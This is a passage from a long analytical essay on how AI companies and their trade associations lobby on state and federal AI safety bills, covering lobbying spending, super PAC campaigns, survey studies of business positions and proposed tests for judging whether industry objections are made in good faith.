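| TechNet | Opposed | Still had concerns | Nearly $200,000 |
| CCIA | Opposed | Called it more reasonable than AB 1064 | $60,000 |
| American Innovators Network | Asked for a veto | Asked for a veto | $40,000 |
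| Common Sense Media | Supported | Withdrew support | Over $94,000 |

The four industry groups together reported spending about $500,000, roughly five times as much as Common Sense Media. But each group worked on many bills, and the filings do not show how much it spent on each. If TechNet had split its spending evenly among a hypothetical 20 bills, only about $10,000 would have gone to AB 1064. The figures also stop in June, before the busiest months. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the author of AB 1064, said that opponents hired new lobbyists at the last minute to fight her. The filings for that period were not yet public in late September, while Governor Newsom was considering the bills.

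Advertising showed more clearly which groups opposed which bills. TechNet spent about $10,000 on Facebook and Instagram ads attacking AB 1064 by name. The American Innovators Network, a startup coalition led by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, spent over $50,000 in three months on ads about California politics, more than it had reported spending on six months of lobbying. Over two dozen of those ads attacked AB 1064.

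Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 in October. The Chamber of Progress and CCIA could fairly say that they had accepted a binding law, although only after lawmakers had weakened it. But they did not have to choose between the bills, and the legislators who wrote them thought Newsom could sign both.

### When can an association's position count as a member's?

OpenAI and Meta, whose chatbots had helped prompt the California bills, do not appear in the table because the public opposition came mostly from associations. Associations were also the main public opponents of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which required developers of the most advanced models to have plans for preventing catastrophes. The legislature passed it in June 2025. That November, Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that the American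 Innovators Network and NetChoice, another industry group, were pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to reject the bill after failing to stop it in the legislature. CCIA and Tech:NYC, a New York technology association, also asked her to veto it, but she signed a modified version.

The Future of Life Institute, which had supported SB 1047, compared the lobbying of seven AI companies in a table that includes the RAISE Act. It wrote that Meta opposed the act "through multiple affiliated groups", but that only groups "with ties to" Google did so. Both entries cite the associations CCIA and Tech:NYC as evidence. Meta's ties were somewhat stronger, since it co-founded Tech:NYC and also belongs to the AI Alliance, which opposed the bill too. The wording used for Google would still be more accurate for both companies, because it doesn't attribute to a company a position that only its associations took.

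Membership in a trade association is weak evidence of a company's position, because companies join for many reasons and an association may follow its most worried members. The evidence is stronger if the company founded or helps run the association, repeats its argument, or is one of the few members the bill would affect. The RAISE Act meets the last condition because it covered only developers of the most advanced models. CCIA probably knew what its members Google and Meta thought of the bill before opposing it.

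A company that disagrees with its trade association can object privately, but outsiders will not know. It can also disagree publicly, write its own letter taking the other side, or leave. Apple wrote to Congress in support of the 2022 federal privacy draft while ITI, an association it belonged to, was warning about the draft's effects. Apple later quit the State Privacy and Security Coalition.

If a company's association opposes a bill and the company doesn't publicly dissent, an observer can fairly report both facts. A company can't be expected to disown every letter its associations send about a thousand state bills, but when a bill applies to only a handful of developers, any of them can easily send a short letter of its own.

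Associations also give companies access to the people who write bills. In May 2026 the ITI Institute, a nonprofit whose parent is ITI, paid for a dozen congressional aides to spend three days in Austin meeting executives from companies such as Google and Nvidia, according to Shaw's (2026) *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*. Four days after the aides returned, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft AI bill, and ITI said it looked forward to working with Congress on "preemptive federal AI legislation".

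Most of the 269-page draft must have been written before the trip, so the timing is poor evidence that the trip shaped it. ITI's statement is also weak evidence of support for the draft's safety audits, because in 2022 ITI welcomed a federal privacy draft and then raised serious objections to it within weeks.

### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Companies' owners and executives can also try to change who writes the laws. They often use super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general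 election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Sources differ on how much Leading the Future has raised. In April 2026 the group announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the figure at just over $75 million. That matches the group's federal filings, which showed $50.8 million by the end of 2025 and another $25 million in the next three months. The larger figure may include pledges, or money held by affiliates that do not file with the Federal Election Commission.

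Leading the Future says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. Its leaders told Axios that they judge candidates by their commitment to "a national regulatory framework on AI", which is a general endorsement that names no bill. Some of the group's choices fit that criterion. In May it endorsed three Democrats who had all said that AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026).

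Leading the Future's largest campaign was against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The group had opposed his original bill but accepted the version that became law, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). It attacked him anyway, calling his views extreme. Josh Vlasto, one of the group's leaders, also accused Anthropic and its investors of spending millions to send Bores to Congress. But the groups Anthropic helped fund joined the race in response to the attacks, so their money cannot explain why the attacks began.

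Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First, a rival network partly funded by Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Before the June primary, Brad Carson, who runs Public First, said, "We win either way." Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had supported the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future failed if it wanted a member of Congress who opposed strict AI rules. It may instead have wanted to warn other lawmakers, in which case Lasher's views matter less and the result is harder to judge, because no filing records the bills that legislators decided not to write. Bores had predicted that the spending would deter them, but later said it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis of election records by The Intercept. The analysis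 found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on Bores.

None of this establishes OpenAI's position, because Brockman gave his own money. In 2026 OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit bill, which went further than the law Bores had sponsored. Some employees evidently disliked the donation, and Lovely (2026) reports on their pressure in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. According to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million. Still, voters and lawmakers could reasonably connect OpenAI with a campaign that its president helped pay for.

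The money on the other side is no easier to follow, because Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the rival network, does not have to name its donors. Anthropic disclosed its own gifts, which had reached $40 million by September, according to *AI money floods into Delaware’s race for AG* (Baker, 2026). The company says this money cannot be used to influence any candidate's election, but Public First Action can spend it on education and advocacy, which leaves more of its other donors' money for campaigns.

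The ads rarely helped voters understand the dispute. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action also ran ads with opposite messages on immigration in different states. Baker reported that a group funded by Public First Action spent $500,000 in Delaware on ads that supported the attorney general and did not appear to mention AI.

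By November, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 congressional races. One of them, Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. It spent more on her race than on any other competitive general election. A watchdog group has accused Leading the Future of breaking disclosure rules by routing more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations.

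### What broader studies found

Studies that cover hundreds of organizations are better evidence of what businesses generally say about AI rules than disputes like these, which attract attention because they are unusually bitter. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) uses responses to a consultation that the European Commission held in 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. Of the 1,216 responses, 505 remained after the removal of those from private citizens, organizations outside the EU and respondents who did not identify themselves. Companies or business associations submitted 201 of the 505.

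The Commission had asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how important it was for a future law to include six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight, record-keeping and clear rules on liability. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each organization's answers and estimated a typical score for each type of organization. They did the same for six questions about the dangers of AI.

| Type of organization | Importance of mandatory requirements | Concern about AI |
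|---|---|---|
| Business | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Academic | 4.54 | 4.39 |
| NGO | 4.72 | 4.60 |
| Other, including unions and public bodies | 4.76 | 4.57 |

Every type of organization supported regulation in some form, but businesses supported it a little less. Technology businesses scored 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could be due to chance. Businesses also wanted laxer rules in countries with stronger AI industries, with the estimated score falling from about 4.4 to 4.1, as one would expect if companies became more cautious when they had more to lose.

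But no bill existed yet, so a company could give human oversight a 5 without knowing who would have to provide it, how often, or what the penalty for failing would be. Everyone in the sample had also given a name, so a company had some reason to sound responsible.

In June 2023, after the European Parliament had adopted its version of the AI Act, about 150 executives signed an open letter asking for laxer rules. The letter is consistent with companies endorsing regulation in general and opposing a concrete bill, but the signers may not have come from the companies that answered in 2020. To measure any shift, a researcher would have to compare what the same companies said before and after there was a draft law.

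American agencies also collect public comments on AI rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the evidence cited in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. They excluded comments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns, used a language model to extract the citations, and compared types of commenters, controlling for comment length.

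Comments of typical length cited about four sources when they came from businesses, nearly seven when they came from trade associations, and nearly ten when they came from universities. Trade associations cited legal sources about 3.3 times as often as individual businesses did, and government sources about 2.3 times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations may divide the work, with companies making informal arguments and associations making the legal case. If so, someone who reads only the companies' comments will miss much of the industry's argument.

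Tran and colleagues also argue that businesses call for "evidence-based policymaking" while citing little evidence themselves, and that these calls may be a way to delay regulation. I would not go that far on this evidence, because a developer that describes its own testing may know a great deal without citing anyone. More importantly, the study did not record whether commenters favored or opposed a rule, so it cannot show whether opponents offered worse evidence than supporters.

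Interviews can reveal some of what written records miss. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions lawmakers consider, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Agenda-setting leaves almost no trace in a lobbying report. But these counts don't measure how often companies use each method or whether it works.

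### Scoring companies

A table of company positions looks more precise than the evidence behind it. The Future of Life Institute's table has 21 entries, covering seven companies on three subjects: the EU AI Act, US state regulation, and preemption. For nine of the entries, the institute found no public information. Eight of those nine are for xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Such an entry could mean that the company did not lobby, lobbied privately, or left the lobbying to an association.

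The other entries in the table depend on how the institute summarized each company's position. On SB 1047, Google's formal position was "oppose unless amended" and Meta's was "concerns", but the institute described Google as opposing the bill and Meta as lobbying against it. It also wrote that OpenAI objected to the bill's outside evaluations and incident reports, though OpenAI's August 2024 letter contains neither objection.

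InfluenceMap, a think tank that scores companies' lobbying on climate policy, offers a better model. It rates a company's general support for climate regulation separately from its positions on specific rules, such as carbon taxes or efficiency standards. It also scores trade associations and accounts for a company's links to them.

An invented example shows why it matters to score companies' general statements separately from their positions on bills. Two AI companies are rated on both, using four bills and a scale from -2 (strong opposition) to +2 (strong support).

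| | General statements | Bill 1 | Bill 2 | Bill 3 | Bill 4 | Average of all five | Average of the bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | +2 | -2 | -2 | -2 | +2 | -0.4 | -1.0 |
| Company B | 0 | -1 | -1 | 0 | 0 | -0.4 | -0.5 |

Company A and Company B both average -0.4 overall, but Company A loudly calls for regulation and opposes most of it, while Company B says little and mildly opposes two bills. Readers can see this difference only if general statements and positions on specific bills are scored separately.

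### Which bills should count?

Any such score also depends on which bills it includes. Reporters have much more reason to cover a company that fights a famous safety bill than one that supports a minor bill. Suppose a company opposes ten bills and supports ten, and the press reports eight cases of opposition and one of support. A reader would see opposition in 89% of the reported cases, when the true figure is 50%.

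Selection bias can also make companies look better than they are. Companies publicize their endorsements, while an association can help stop a bill in committee without any reporter noticing. More than 100 AI bills became law in 38 states in 2025, Shaw notes, and many more failed. A researcher who counted only the bills that made the news would miss most of them.

A tally of a company's positions can mislead even when it covers many bills. A company could support 30 bills that fund research, oppose all three that would bind it, and truthfully say it supported 91% of the bills on which it took a position. It would be fairer to choose the bills before looking at anyone's position, for example by including every bill that would put a safety duty on AI developers and passed at least one chamber. Each company's position should also be recorded at fixed dates, since bills and positions both change.

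OpenAI's record looks very different depending on which bills are counted. Among the bills discussed here, it supported four (AB 3211, two Illinois bills and the Kids Online Safety Act) and opposed two (SB 1047 and the Massachusetts evaluation requirement). Of those that would require developers to guard against catastrophic harm, it supported one and opposed two. SB 53 counts as neither supported nor opposed, because OpenAI did not formally oppose it.

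## How can an observer tell a good-faith objection from a pretext?

A count of the bills a company supported and opposed does not explain its reasons for opposition. Legislators have to judge those reasons while negotiating with companies, and in 2024 several publicly described how they do it.

### What some legislators count as good faith

Legislators from both parties and several states held an online news conference to urge technology companies not to block AI regulation. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers call out tech industry lobbying on AI regulation* describes the event as a rare case of legislators openly criticizing lobbying. The legislators had meant it for reporters, but lobbyists obtained the link and filled the virtual room, and one scheduled speaker could not get in.

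James Maroney, the Connecticut state senator who organized the event, said, "When people come with good faith suggestions, we work with them." He said that asking him to "delete sections one to 18 of a bill" was not good faith. A week earlier, a lobbyist for the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) had emailed him to suggest a "significant scale down" of his AI bill. The attached text kept only the section on election deepfakes.

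Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas representative, and Michelle Maldonado, a Virginia delegate, advised lobbyists not to ask for exemptions for their own industry or type of company. Capriglione was "incredibly dismayed" that several companies had asked for state AI rules the year before and were now fighting them. He didn't name the companies, so nobody can check the claim. Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues similarly reported in *First major attempts to regulate AI face headwinds from all sides* that the industry offered "tentative support" for the bills but resisted measures to hold it accountable.

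CTA replied that differing state laws, however well-meaning, would hurt American competitiveness. TechNet said it was meeting with the bills' sponsors.

Maroney's standard is useful because it measures how much of a bill would remain after a suggested change. But he was judging criticism of his own bill, and a group can object to nearly every section in good faith. CTA's proposal is harder to reconcile with its argument for uniform national rules, because CTA was willing to leave Connecticut with its own deepfake law.

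The six tests below use evidence that outsiders can often find. None of them is conclusive.

### Does the objection cite a provision and describe it correctly?

Anyone can check whether an objection describes a clause correctly, and lawmakers can rewrite the clause if the objection is right. The Colorado Technology Association's complaint about the definition of AI passes this test, since the bill's sponsor agreed to change the definition. Y Combinator's warning about jail does not, because SB 1047's perjury clause would not have applied to a developer who honestly failed to foresee misuse.

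The test is unfair to people who reject a bill's whole design. Fortune (2024) reported that opponents of SB 1047 argued it should regulate uses of AI instead of the models themselves. Andrew Ng told the magazine that there were "sensible proposals for AI regulations" and that SB 1047 was not among them. The objection to regulating models applies to the whole bill, so citing a section would not make it clearer. The test also favors companies with good lawyers, who can find a real fault in almost any long bill.

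### Did the company offer replacement text?

A company that proposes specific text shows what it would accept, and others can hold it to that. Anthropic did this on SB 1047. OpenAI's letter on the same bill proposed no changes, but OpenAI thanked Scott Wiener's staff for engaging with the company "over the last several months", so it may have made suggestions in private.

Replacement text can also remove most of a bill's force, as CTA's would have done. McQue reported that Google helped write state chatbot bills while pushing for loopholes. Lehane (2025) offered California a specific substitute, a European code or a federal agreement, but it would have left the state with little to enforce. An observer should therefore ask which duties would remain after the change and who could enforce them.

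Failing to offer an alternative proposal is weaker evidence of pretext when the objector is a small group. Unlike Google, a coalition of startups may not have a lawyer to spare to draft one.

### Did its position change once lawmakers met the objection?

This test applies the definition of good faith directly, so a clear result is stronger evidence than a result from any of the other tests. Three BSA members reportedly came to support AB 3211 after lawmakers removed the rules that BSA disliked.

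A company's continued opposition to a bill after it is amended is usually weak evidence of pretext, because lawmakers tend to concede only part of what the company wants. After the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047, for example, a company could still object to the fines or to state regulation of frontier models.

A company may also change its position for some other reason. The National Association of Manufacturers began backing a Medicare compromise after an election it had lost, though the other side had conceded nothing. Facebook supported AB 375 after lawmakers had removed most of the right to sue, but it may have done so because a stricter ballot measure was days away from qualifying.

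### Does it work for the alternative it says it prefers?

A company that wants Congress to act instead of a state should put some effort into a federal bill with binding duties. Philip Morris did this on tobacco. In 2004 the House rejected a bill the company supported, and sponsors reintroduced it in both chambers in March 2005, according to UCSF (2005). The company still backed FDA regulation when Congress passed it in 2009.

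The test matters most when a company cites the alternative as a reason for states to wait. During the 2025 fight over the ten-year bar on state AI laws, the news site Common Dreams quoted Larson, a state senator, who said a moratorium would have been understandable "if there was a better alternative that was being offered at the federal level", but that there was none.

Observers can't easily judge a company's good faith by the effort it puts into policy work. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that OpenAI hired several experienced policy staff, including a former Meta policy manager to lead its state work in the Southeast. The hiring fits Lehane's plan to build a national standard out of state laws, but the same staff could just as easily lobby against a strict bill.

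The alternative a company supports may also be too lenient to reveal much. OpenAI backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill limiting liability for catastrophes. The bill would protect only developers that had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. Those conditions are real, but a company that disliked all regulation would probably back the bill too. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reported that Anthropic was backing an opposing bill in Illinois at the time.

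### Do its associations and political spending agree with its statements?

A company can sound constructive while other groups fight the bill for it. Philip Morris's internal files show this happening after Massachusetts passed a law requiring cigarette makers to disclose their ingredients by brand. In January 1997, according to *Hiding in the Shadows*, someone in the company's legal department sent a draft of its arguments to be passed on to a public relations firm. A week later, the firm emailed a list of "facts" to trade groups. Groups representing fuel retailers and convenience stores then told the state that the rules would hurt local businesses, while the tobacco companies stayed away from the hearing.

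That March, Philip Morris paid for a poll of 2,000 adults that tested four arguments against disclosure.

| Argument | Smokers who found it very or fairly good | Nonsmokers |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty states should not have 50 different sets of rules | 75% | 68% |
| Tobacco companies have a right to keep competitors from copying their formulas | 71% | 61% |
| Disclosure would create another bureaucracy at taxpayers' expense | 66% | 59% |
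| The federal government already reviews the ingredients | 62% | 55% |

The patchwork argument won the poll, so a company has a reason to make it even when it is more worried about something else, such as its trade secrets. The poll does not prove that Philip Morris was insincere, since a company can believe an argument and also check whether it persuades people.

Allies may also have their own reasons to oppose a bill. A convenience store that sells cigarettes would lose money if manufacturers withdrew their brands, no matter who told the owner about the risk.

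Personal donations raise a similar difficulty. In June 2026 OpenAI said that it "does not direct the activities" of Leading the Future, the super PAC network that its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, says this is hard to reconcile with a Wall Street Journal report that Lehane took part in early conversations about the need to shape industry-friendly policies. Both could be true, because a person can help start a group without running it. But Lehane's involvement is better evidence about OpenAI than Brockman's donation is, because Lehane runs the company's lobbying.

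### Do critics with no stake share the objection?

An objection is more likely to be sound if people who would gain nothing from it share it, though it may still not be the company's real reason. These critics also give an observer some idea of how many bills a sincere supporter of regulation would find fault with. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, strongly opposed the ten-year bar on state AI laws. Yet StateScoop quoted its associate director of legislative activism, Hayley Tsukayama, as writing that many state AI proposals "struggle to find the right balance" between innovation and speech on one side and consumer protection and equal opportunity on the other.

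Most critics have some stake in the outcome. In late 2025 dozens of state attorneys general asked Congress not to block state AI laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). State legislators later made a similar request about the Obernolte-Trahan draft. Both groups know the subject well, but they were also defending their own powers.

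### How much does repeated opposition prove?

A company's opposition to bill after bill suggests it is insincere, but this evidence is weaker the more often a sincere company would have opposed the same bills.

Suppose an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to support regulation sincerely or to use its objections as pretexts. Suppose also that a sincere company would oppose 60% of bills, because many bills are flawed, and a pretextual one would oppose 95%. Each opposition then multiplies the odds of pretext by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.58. After five independent oppositions, the odds of pretext are about 9.95 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

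If the bills are bad enough that a sincere company would oppose 90% of them, the same record is much weaker evidence of pretext. If an insincere company would oppose 95%, each opposition multiplies the odds of insincerity by only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, and five of them raise the probability from 50% to about 57%.

| Independent oppositions | Probability of pretext if a sincere company opposes 60% | If it opposes 90% |
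|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 61% | 51% |
| 3 | 80% | 54% |
| 5 | 91% | 57% |

A company's critics and defenders can therefore agree about everything it did and still disagree about its motives, because they disagree about the bills.

A company's response after lawmakers meet its objection can be as strong a piece of evidence as several ordinary oppositions. Suppose lawmakers fully meet the objection, and a pretextual company is four times as likely as a sincere one to keep opposing the bill. If the company does keep opposing it, the odds of pretext rise fourfold. It would take about three ordinary oppositions to raise the odds that much in the 60% case (1.58 × 1.58 × 1.58 is about 4), and about 26 in the 90% case.

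Supporting a bill is also evidence of good faith. If a sincere company opposes 60% of bills and a pretextual one opposes 95%, and neither stays neutral, they support 40% and 5% respectively. One act of support then divides the odds of pretext by eight. For a company with five oppositions and one act of support, the probability of pretext would be about 55%, down from 91% with the oppositions alone. This applies only to bills that would bind the company, since a pretextual company would readily support a bill like SB 3444.

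The result also depends on the observer's initial estimate. Someone who initially puts the probability of pretext at 20% reaches about 71% after five oppositions in the 60% case, instead of 91%.

All of these calculations assume that the bills are independent, meaning that once an observer knows whether a company is sincere, its response to one bill doesn't help predict its response to the next. State bills often aren't independent. The Illinois audit law closely mirrors California's and New York's AI safety laws apart from the audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In an open letter published by IAPP, legislators in a multistate AI working group promised to "share resources". Privacy bills in many states copied Virginia's text.

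If five states consider the same text, a company that sincerely dislikes one clause will oppose all five bills. Its five letters count as one objection, so the probability of pretext in the 60% case should be about 61%, not 91%. Support works the same way, so OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois law is informative mainly because of the audits, which the other two laws lacked.

### Applying the tests to four records

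The table applies the six tests to companies discussed in earlier sections. "Unclear" means the public evidence is too thin or has more than one good explanation.

| Test | Facebook on privacy | OpenAI on state AI bills | Anthropic on federal preemption | Philip Morris on tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a provision correctly | Unclear. It called the 2018 ballot measure "flawed" | Partly. General on SB 1047, more specific on Massachusetts | Yes. The bar would have lasted ten years and set no federal rules | Yes. It named the FDA act's limits on what companies could say |
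| Offered replacement text | Unclear. It pointed to the GDPR as a model | Not in its SB 1047 letter; offered Illinois-style audits in Massachusetts | Yes, though it later called its own preemption clause imprecise | Yes. It helped negotiate the FDA bill |
| Changed position once lawmakers met the objection | Unclear. It backed AB 375 with a ballot measure looming | Yes on AB 3211; otherwise unclear | Unclear. Congress has not met its conditions | Unclear. It backed the FDA act with some objections unmet |
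| Works for its preferred alternative | Unclear | Yes in 2026, in Illinois | Partly. It circulated a draft that its chief executive had not read | Yes, for at least five years |
| Associations and spending agree | No. TechNet opposed APRA | Unclear. Its president gave his own money | Partly. A network it helps fund backed the RAISE Act's sponsor | No. It organized other businesses against Massachusetts |
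| Critics with no stake agree | Unclear. Outsiders split over preemption | Partly. Some members of Congress shared its view of SB 1047 | Yes on the ten-year bar; no on its own draft | Unclear |

Adding up the cells would be a mistake, because how a company responds to a full concession is stronger evidence than whether its objection cites a specific clause. The table has only one clear example of such a response, OpenAI's on AB 3211, and that bill was about labeling, not catastrophic harm.

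OpenAI's column also combines two periods, with most of its worst results from 2024 and most of its better ones from 2026. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom that it "strongly supports" SB 1119, a California bill on chatbots and children's safety. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote that bill, had written the stricter chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed the year before. OpenAI added that SB 1119 builds on measures it already advances through its products, so complying may require few changes. Still, the letter supports a state rule, whereas OpenAI once wanted the federal government to exempt it from state AI laws.

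Anthropic's results depend on which of its statements an observer uses. Before the backlash against its federal draft, a spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in Anthropic's framework and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The company promised to revise the preemption language only after the backlash. The earlier statement is probably the better guide to what Anthropic was asking Congress for at the time.

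A company can deceive the public about its product and still sincerely want a particular bill to pass. Philip Morris showed more good faith on regulation than its reputation would suggest. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that it and other tobacco companies had violated racketeering law, and in May 2009 an appeals court upheld the ruling, describing "deceits perpetrated with knowledge of their falsity". Three weeks later, Congress passed the FDA act with Philip Morris's support.

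The company may also have had self-interested reasons for wanting the bill. Glantz and colleagues describe a 1998 white paper in which the company argued that "reasonable" FDA authority would let adults accept the inherent risks of smoking while the government kept them informed of those risks. They read the paper as a sign that the company expected regulation to shift liability away from cigarette makers.

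### The case against judging sincerity

Bargaining is the most obvious difficulty. A company that announces the strictest bill it would accept will probably get that bill. Suppose a developer would accept an outside evaluation every 120 days but would prefer one a year. If it says at the first hearing that it would accept the 120-day schedule, lawmakers have no reason to offer anything milder. If it opposes the bill until the last week, it may get 180 days. Until then, a sincere company that bargains hard looks the same as one that wants no bill.

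Observers can partly avoid this problem by waiting for the final text. California's governor cannot rewrite a bill, so a company that asks for a veto is no longer bargaining over that text. It may still hope for a milder bill the following year, as when SB 53 followed SB 1047. In New York, Governor Hochul signed a modified version of the RAISE Act, so bargaining there could continue after the legislature voted.

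Concessions can also come with new burdens, which makes it hard to say whether lawmakers met an objection. Business Law Today describes several important concessions that the bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, made in Colorado's failed deal of August 2025, but the deal also included the new joint-liability clause. When the deal fell apart, Rodriguez told the state Senate that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability" (KUNC, 2025).

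Technology companies rejected a deal in which Colorado lawmakers made concessions but added a new liability clause. Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) explains that the clause would have made developers jointly liable for discrimination against consumers they never dealt with directly. Some public bodies objected to the clause too, according to The Sum & Substance. Rodriguez's account makes the companies look impossible to satisfy, and an observer who recorded only the concessions and the refusal would have counted this as strong evidence of pretext. To find out whether the companies were objecting in good faith, lawmakers would have had to offer the same deal without the new clause.

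Companies can also learn to pass any test they know observers use. A lawyer can cite a clause and attach an amendment in an afternoon. A company can let a trade association oppose a bill for it, or endorse the mildest bill available. Politico describes the state AI laws that OpenAI favors as having "relatively few regulatory teeth". Even the Illinois audits, the strongest evidence in OpenAI's favor, do not begin until January 2028, so the endorsement will require little of the company before then.

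Observers should give the most weight to support that helps pass a bill with burdensome requirements, and very little to the tone or detail of a company's letters, which are easier to fake. A company that endorses a strict bill only to improve its image still has to obey the law if the bill passes, and the public gets the same protection as if the company had meant it.

The most serious objection to judging motives is that they may not matter. If nobody has published standards for AI evaluators, Massachusetts has a problem whether CCIA raised it to improve the bill or to kill it. A legislator who dismisses the complaint because of its source could pass a law that doesn't work. A company can also sincerely believe that a bill will drive developers out of the state and be wrong.

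It makes sense to examine the objection before the company, because some objections can be checked without knowing the company's motives. A legislator can read SB 1047's perjury clause, for example, without knowing why Y Combinator brought it up. But other claims depend on information that only the company has. Only OpenAI knows how much staff time an evaluation every 120 days would take, and only a company can say whether it would drop its opposition in return for an amendment. On these questions, legislators have to decide how far to trust the company, and its record on earlier bills is some of the best evidence they have.
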